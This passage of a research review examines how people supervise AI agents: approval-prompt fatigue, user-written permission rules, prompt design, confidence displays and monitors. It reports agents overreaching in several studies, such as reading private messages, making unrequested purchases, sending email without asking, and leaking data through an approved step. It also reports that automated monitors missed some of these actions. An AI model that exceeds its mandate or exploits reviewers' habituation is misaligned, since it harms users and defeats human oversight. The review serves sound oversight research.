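The last explanation is plausible. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose.

Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can compute their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told dangerous prompts from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code's users do, d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, the same rate as for dangerous ones, d′ would be 0, meaning they were no more likely to refuse a dangerous prompt than a harmless one.

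Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and published the result when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider safety claims.

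Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In its tests, the automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment therefore supports replacing inattentive review with auto mode, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than careful review.

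Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

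### When frequent approval is a sign of habit

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. But if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% too. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are sometimes willing to refuse, but a rejection may only mean that the user wants to change one step. Approving a plan also carries the risk that the agent may not follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recounts that experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

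Many people turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. Reports like these can't show how often skipping prompts leads to problems, but they suggest that too many prompts can lead people to turn them off.

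The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study describe both habit and selective attention. The researchers interviewed 18 people and then ran a survey in which 107 respondents answered questions about permissions. The answers below overlap.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
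| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain more access more closely | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

One interviewee said that after repeatedly seeing similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another compared the interruptions to having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of using an agent. Most respondents say they save their attention for risky requests, which is sensible. However, most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. The testers and respondents were different people in different settings, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to be wary of people's reports of how careful they are.

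Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools that learn permissions from past behaviour shouldn't assume every approval reflects a lasting preference. For example, suppose Dana approved thirty payments because she was rushing to finish before lunch. Her clicks don't show that she wants the agent to pay without asking, but a tool that treated them as a preference would permanently stop asking her.

Experience with an agent can also change how people supervise it. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, although The Decoder describes that increase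 as small. Some may have moved from checking each step to watching for problems.

### Rules that leave the decision for later

People worn out by repeated prompts could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and getting to the airport. The person's stated tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

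Yan compared three designs. In per-action approval, participants allowed or denied every action. In automated review, an AI model had decided beforehand which actions could go ahead and which needed the participant's approval. In the third design, participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

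| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated review in this study sent all seven overreach actions to the participants and blocked none itself, unlike Anthropic's auto mode. The first two columns therefore both show what people did when asked. The gap of about 6 points between them could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

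People who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference between the rules and automated review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs, so the rules group didn't get much more done in exchange for the extra overreach.

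The rules did little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions that the rules group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Even for private information, where "never" would have stopped two overreach actions without blocking anything useful, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, so their choice was understandable.

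It is less clear why people with rules approved so much more when asked. The gap can't be due to the strictest participants choosing "never" and leaving only the more lenient ones to answer prompts. Suppose the rules group had received prompts for all 245 actions, and had denied everything its "never" rules blocked and approved everything its "allow" rules let through. It would still have approved 148 of them (60.4%), compared with 40.3% in the per-action group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, so that each remaining prompt seemed like a formality, but Yan's experiment didn't test this.

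Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. A developer who only asked customers whether they felt in control would have missed the difference in overreach.

### Overreach that people may have wanted

In the per-action results, participants blocked 59.6% of overreach and 5.9% of required actions. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, which means they could tell the two apart fairly well. The criterion is about 0.7 in the direction of approving (−0.7 with the sign convention used for Dana's approvals), so they tended to approve when unsure. With the same d′ and no bias either way, they would have blocked about 82% of overreach, but also about 18% of required actions.

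Whether their leniency was a mistake depends on what they wanted.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
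| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The percentages show how many of the people who saw each prompt approved it. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, probably because they thought it was helpful, so counting those approvals as failures of oversight seems wrong. Excluding the call raises the share of overreach that the per-action group blocked from 60% to 68%, and raises its d′ to about 2.0. The rules group's higher approval rate doesn't depend on the call, since that group had the highest rate for every action.

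Some approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day, participants answered general questions about what they would allow. In the rules group, 56 overreach prompts were for actions about which the same person had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. The wording may be one reason. The earlier questions stated that the user hadn't asked for the action, while the prompts during the day only described it, for example "Read your recent bank transactions". People may have forgotten what their request covered. A developer could test this by adding a line such as "You did not ask for this" to a random half of such prompts.

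The study was only partly randomized. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random but later recruited extra participants only for the rules group. In the original random sample, which had just 16 people in that group, rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval, so the later recruits don't explain the result. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board, though participants gave consent and the simulation used no real accounts. Participants also couldn't lose money. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and people who live with their own rules for months might write better ones.

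### What people want an agent to ask about

Approval prompts can matter to people even when they rarely refuse permission. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send messages. They rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
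|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest for the email, which the students couldn't take back and somebody else would read. All 20 objected that the agent had sent it without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user thinks the agent did the work well enough but regrets that it acted without permission. Oh and colleagues found a similar loss of trust when an agent did correct work but skipped a confirmation the user had required.

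The OpenClaw students hadn't required an approval prompt. One student acknowledged telling the agent to write and send the email, as the task specified, but still expected it to wait for a final check. Following the instruction literally would therefore have gone against what that student wanted, which is an argument for prompts before irreversible actions even when the user has already authorised them.

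The researchers conclude that irreversibility and visibility to others matter more than high stakes, because the assignment check had the highest stakes but didn't lower trust. That comparison is weak because the agent only checked the assignment and left the risky step of submitting it to the students. The email also had the lowest success rating, which may explain part of the fall in trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first, so the students' reaction may not apply to agents that show a preview.

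The study is better evidence about where people want prompts than about whether prompts protect them. A student who wants to see every email before it goes out may still approve one with the wrong attachment.

### Showing what an action will do

People might catch more problems if the prompt contained the information they needed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Dana's work. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal that the file contains more than the totals.

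The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which makes it possible to calculate both sensitivity (how well people told harmful requests from harmless ones) and leaning (their general tendency to approve or refuse).

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Criterion | Median time |
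|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | −0.8 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | −0.6 | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | −0.3 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | −0.2 | 33 seconds |

People who saw more informative prompts were better at recognising harmful requests and less inclined to approve. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the combined effect may have reduced harmful approvals further, by an estimated 7.9 points, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. With only 20 people per prompt and no preregistration, the estimates of how well people recognised harmful requests (d′) are also rough. Hossain and colleagues don't say whether they assigned people to the prompts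 at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The better prompts take longer to read. If Dana answers 40 prompts a morning, switching from the short description to the best version would raise her reading time from about 11 minutes to 22. She might start skimming, and an experiment with 12 requests can't show whether she would. Even careful reading may not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks, and they were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Many had made checks, but these were too general to reveal the problem.

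Hossain and colleagues also tested an automated monitor that tracks where data came from and blocks actions that break the user's limits. One agent did something unauthorised in 52 of 120 attack runs without the monitor and in 6 with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless runs without the monitor and 100 with it. The tests used simulated tasks, small models and complete records of what the agent had done. The results suggest it is sensible to have software enforce limits the user has already stated and have people decide about cases those limits don't cover.

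### Why rare dangers get through

Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 55.0% of harmful requests even with the worst-performing prompt, while Anthropic's testers approved 86.4%. The studies used different requests and different people, but they also differed in how often requests were harmful. Half of the requests were harmful in Hossain and colleagues' study, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt per session. Someone who has just seen fifty harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

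In signal detection theory, the best approval policy depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose Dana has a d′ of 1.8 and one request in 100 is harmful. If approving a harmful request is no worse than denying a harmless one, she should approve almost everything, including about 95% of the harmful requests. If it is 100 times as bad, she should block about 82% of the harmful requests. Approving quickly could therefore be reasonable for calendar entries and reckless for payments to new suppliers.

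Dangerous requests were rare in Anthropic's test and testers lost nothing by approving them, so their leniency may partly have been reasonable. At work, the same leniency could do serious harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, and proposes a study of real reviewers as the next step.

### A trial to separate habit from reasonable consent

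People may approve an unsafe request because clicking has become a habit, because they have come to trust the agent, or because they want the action. A trial could separate these explanations by giving people the same experience of the agent with and without the clicking. Participants would run an office like Dana's for a bonus, losing part of it for each forged payment they approved and a smaller part for each genuine payment they denied. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups.

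| Group | What happens before the test |
|---|---|
| Many prompts | They allow or deny 60 harmless actions |
| Many actions, no prompts | They watch the agent carry out the same 60 actions on its own |
| Few prompts | They allow or deny 5 harmless actions |

Everyone then answers the same prompts in random order. The prompts include some routine requests, a forged invoice from a new account, a genuine invoice from a new account, and an unrequested offer from the agent to phone a supplier. The genuine invoice lets researchers check whether people refuse the forgery more often than a harmless request that looks just as unusual, which Anthropic's experiment did not measure.

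If clicking creates the habit, people who answered 60 prompts will approve more forgeries than people who watched the same 60 actions. The developer should then ask less often and save prompts for payments that could do real damage. If those two groups approve equally many forgeries, and both approve more than the group with few prompts, experience with a reliable agent is the better explanation. Cutting the number of prompts would then do little, and users would need to know where the agent is less reliable.

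The phone call tests whether people want what they approve. A random half of participants say before the session whether they would want such a call, and the rest say afterwards, with as much time as they like. Some answer beforehand because people who have already made a choice may defend it. If people approve the call and also say they want it, their approval is reasonable consent, even though the call goes beyond the task. If they approve it at the prompt but reject it when they have time to think, they clicked to approve without really deciding.

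Based on Anthropic's figures, a trial would need roughly 105 people per group to detect a fall in refusals from 17% to 5%. If clicking accounts for only half of that fall, the trial would have to detect a difference between 11% and 5%, which takes about 320 people per group, or 960 across three groups.

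## Do explanations, confidence displays and warnings make trust more accurate?

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, prompts with more facts helped people recognise harmful requests. Developers can also show users the agent's reasons for recommending an action and its confidence level. Suppose the office agent proposes to pay the forged invoice and adds, "The letterhead and amount match earlier invoices from this supplier. Confidence: 92%."

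One view is that Dana will now rely on the agent more selectively. She can see that it checked the letterhead but not the account number, so she will check the number herself. The opposing view is that she will take a sensible reason and a precise percentage as signs of competence and click "allow" sooner than she would have without them.

On either view, she may approve more genuine invoices, but she should approve fewer forged ones if she has become more selective and more of them if she has become more deferential.

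### The record up to 2023

When an AI is far more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI usually had this advantage in the early studies that seemed to show that explanations help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%.

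Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

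Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with confidence alone and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so people relied on the AI more without getting better at telling when it was right. On the book reviews, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they therefore learned to rely on it less.

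They also showed people arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but when they doubted it they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not rise significantly.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested a substitute and explained its suggestion, and it identified the correct ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

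| | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a pause or a click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Because the totals are almost equal, people in the middle column must also have followed right suggestions less often, roughly 67% of the time instead of 72%. That drop of about 5 points is smaller than the 16-point drop for wrong suggestions, so they did become more selective. Their overall accuracy barely rose because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a developer who chose a design by customer ratings would probably have chosen the wrong one.

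Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23 on a scale similar to d, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence displays had a significant effect on how well people and AI did together.

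The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust advice about it.

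Explanations may still have effects that this result doesn't show. The analysis measured performance, and an explanation that improves performance when the AI is right and worsens it when the AI is wrong can have an average effect near zero. The analysis also compared experiments that differed in many other ways.

### Showing evidence instead of an argument

Later experiments tested which kinds of information help. In the Google DeepMind study of AI-generated sentences, Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI assistance with none, using about 72 raters for each. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

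| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (not a significant change) |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
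| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Quoted evidence was the only assistance that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong, so it made raters better at telling the two cases apart. One likely reason is that a quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. For the forged invoice, this would mean showing Dana the old and new account numbers side by side, without adding that the invoice looks genuine.

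The advantage of evidence may be fragile. Evidence raised accuracy on these sentences overall (p = .023), but it was the best of nine kinds of assistance, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value of about .006. The advantage also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A display that helps a new bookkeeper might therefore not help an experienced one.

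Research on citations partly supports showing people evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments in which a chatbot cited the data behind its claims. In one, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they had citations. In the other, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. Ideally, citations would have both effects, but each experiment found only one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an earlier study in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer only weakly, perhaps because a link can reassure people who never open it.

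*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, and those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This fits the results for the sentences, but participants chose what to use, so people who already doubted the AI may have looked for evidence.

Many current AI models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often see that text or a summary of it. This text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether the text helps people who can't check the answer themselves. They showed high school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and paid them 25 cents for each correct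 judgment of whether the AI was right. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
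| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In the table, people distinguished correct from incorrect answers equally well whether they saw the full reasoning or arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved this ability is therefore stronger than the table supports. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, so the arguments for and against are the better choice when a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, as with payments.

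With only 25 people per version, even the rise from 54% to 60% could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues also found no significant difference when they showed raters two opposing arguments, so the evidence for this kind of explanation remains weak.

### When the agent shows its plan

An agent that shows its plan before acting gives the user a chance to catch mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated tasks, including buying currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Three of the six plans were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated as perfect or distrusted any other plan.

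| What participants could change | Calibrated trust in the plan | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 3.8 | 54% |
| The agent's actions | 50% | 3.8 | 53% |
| The plan | 50% | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 50% | 3.7 | 56% |

A person who trusted every plan would score 50%, and most participants trusted nearly every plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, participants trusted 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones. Being able to change the plan or the actions didn't improve calibration or significantly change participants' ratings of the agent on a trust questionnaire.

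Some of this trust was more reasonable than the score implies, because a flawed plan can still work. The credit card plan had a quality of only 3 out of 5, but the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency plan was a clearer failure because it put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one unless someone changed the plan. Yet between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

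Involvement helped when there was a mistake people could fix. When they could change the agent's actions but not its plan, correct results on the trip task rose from 6% to 23%, because some people stopped the agent from choosing an unsuitable itinerary. But people who could edit plans also damaged good ones. On the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing lowered the share of correct results from about 92% to 78%. Changing plans and actions also took more mental effort.

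Every participant saw a plan, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one raises or lowers trust. Participants earned a bonus of 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result, but nothing for judging the agent accurately. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. A current agent would probably make fewer planning mistakes, and people might find the remaining ones even harder to notice.

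### Confidence in numbers, colours and words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detail about uncertainty makes people more careful. Its 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions using prewritten AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw uncertainty shown as a bar for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words.

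Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. The bar and the step scores didn't change agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. With step scores, people also used web searches and links less to check answers themselves, perhaps because they felt the answers had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, so the experiment found no clear sign that they helped people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones.

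In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who received the AI's advice in separate parts overruled wrong advice less often, so more detail about an AI's output doesn't necessarily make people more critical of it.

A confidence display can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if confidence is higher on the right ones. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used scores like those current models produce, which often stay high when the answer is wrong. They also selected answers to balance right with wrong and high uncertainty with low. If high uncertainty was as common on right answers as on wrong ones, nobody could have used the scores to tell them apart.

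Even accurate confidence scores may not help much. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that each of five invoices is genuine, and one is a forgery. The score is exactly right, but Dana can't use it to work out which invoice to reject.

Wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Lower reliance on wrong answers doesn't by itself show that users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An agent that says "I'm not sure" mostly when it is wrong helps users decide which answers to trust, but if it says so every time, they can only trust all its answers less.

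### Warnings, disclaimers and refusals

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can help people tell them apart only by leading them to check. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which disclaimers about an AI model's limitations reduced excessive trust. Lower trust may be useful when people trust an AI too much, but it isn't evidence that they can pick out its mistakes.

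In Jain and colleagues' experiment, every kind of assistance came with warnings that the information could be misleading. Raters still relied too much on the versions that gave a verdict with reasoning or confidence. No version left out the warnings, so the experiment can't show whether over-reliance would have been worse without them.

An agent can also refuse to answer when it is unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people's own doubts change when an AI almost always gives an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer.

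In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult an AI declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when people were not paid for accuracy, those without AI were right 27.5% of the time and those with access to it 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average ratings were 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

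Financial stakes made people somewhat more careful. In one experiment, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. People with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 2% without stakes. They also consulted the AI less and were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. They still lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without AI lost about half a cent. In another experiment, when the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

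The researchers chose these questions because their AI answered them wrongly almost every time, so the experiments measure over-reliance but cannot measure calibration. With a reliable AI, declining less often would usually be an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the effect because the advice was bad. But participants couldn't know this in advance, and many had probably received good answers from other AIs. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested an AI that is usually right.

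The researchers also didn't test any safeguards, as IBM Think points out in an article based on an interview with Capraro. A follow-up could have the AI say "I don't know" to half the questions it would otherwise get wrong. If people then declined those questions too, the refusals would have restored some of their caution. The follow-up should also measure how people treat the AI's remaining answers, because they may trust those answers more if the AI sometimes admits ignorance.

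Jain and colleagues tested something close to a refusal. They accepted the AI's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other sentences to human raters. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters could see the AI's evidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. The AI's confidence was useful because it determined who would judge each sentence, and no rater had to interpret a percentage. An office agent could similarly let Dana decide on payments to new accounts, without recommending anything.

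### Information or a show of competence?

Experiments with arguments and verdicts mostly support the idea that people defer more, while those with evidence give some support to the idea that they become more selective. But most of them compare a display with no display. A more decisive test would compare a display that contains useful information with one that looks the same but contains none.

Suppose participants judge 20 genuine and 20 forged invoices, and the agent gives the wrong recommendation on half of them. One group sees only the recommendation. A second group also sees confidence scores that are usually higher when the agent is right. A third sees scores from a different method, which are just as high on average but no higher when the agent is right. Both sets of scores can be real output from an AI model. The two views predict different results, illustrated here with made-up numbers.

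| | Recommendation only | Uninformative scores | Informative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people use the information | Follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice | 80% and 60% | 88% and 45% |
| If people see a sign of competence | 80% and 60% | 88% and 70% | 88% and 70% |

Participants could decide once after seeing the recommendation and again after seeing the score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a staged design like this to separate the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. The researchers could test explanations the same way, comparing one that mentions the unfamiliar account number with an equally fluent one that mentions only the letterhead.

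The main outcome is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If that gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, detecting an 8-point difference between two groups takes about 120 people in each. The researchers should then repeat the test after participants have judged a few hundred invoices, because evidence no longer helped Jain and colleagues' raters once they had practice.

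## Do answers about described agents predict behaviour with real ones?

Researchers have learned most of what they know about blame for AI agents from people who read about an incident, and about approval prompts from people who used them. Vignettes are a quicker way to test a new prompt, but they are worth using only if people's answers about a described agent predict how they behave with a real one, or at least which of two prompts will work better.

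### Surveys checked against real votes

The strongest evidence for vignettes comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities held referendums until 2003 on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, then accepted or rejected the person in a secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Respondents judged invented applicants who varied in the seven characteristics listed in the leaflets, such as age, education and country of origin.

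Origin mattered most in the real votes. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey tested five formats, which presented the same facts about applicants either in a paragraph, as in a vignette, or in a table. Respondents judged one applicant at a time or two together, and one group had to choose between the two. The researchers also gave the forced-choice format to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

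| Survey format | Average error | Largest error | Match with real votes | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two in a table, choose one | 4 points | 21 points | 0.58 | – |
| Two in paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 0.49 | 63% |
| One in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 0.49 | 70% |
| One in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 0.44 | 72% |
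| Two in a table, choose one (students and staff) | 7 points | 28 points | 0.23 | – |

Each error is the difference between a detail's effect in the survey and its effect in the votes, for 21 details such as being Turkish rather than Dutch. The match is the correlation between two sets of predicted rejection rates for the real applicants, one from the survey and one from a model of the votes.

The average errors make the weaker formats look better than they were, because most of the 21 effects were close to zero. If the four large origin effects were about 17 points each and the rest averaged 1 point, a survey that found no effects would have an average error of 4 points. The single vignette did no better, and it missed the main result, since none of its origin effects differed significantly from zero. This is a serious problem for vignette research because the single vignette is probably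 the most widely used of these designs, according to Hainmueller and colleagues.

The likely reason is inattention. People who saw two applicants together spent about 60% more time on the task and were less likely to accept everyone. A study of the office agent could show two incidents side by side that have the same prompt but differ in whether the bank can reverse the payment. Readers would then have something to compare without learning that the study is about prompts.

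Even the best format underestimated how many of the real applicants would fail, predicting 21% when the actual figure was 37%. A vignette study may therefore show which details matter without showing how often people will approve or refuse.

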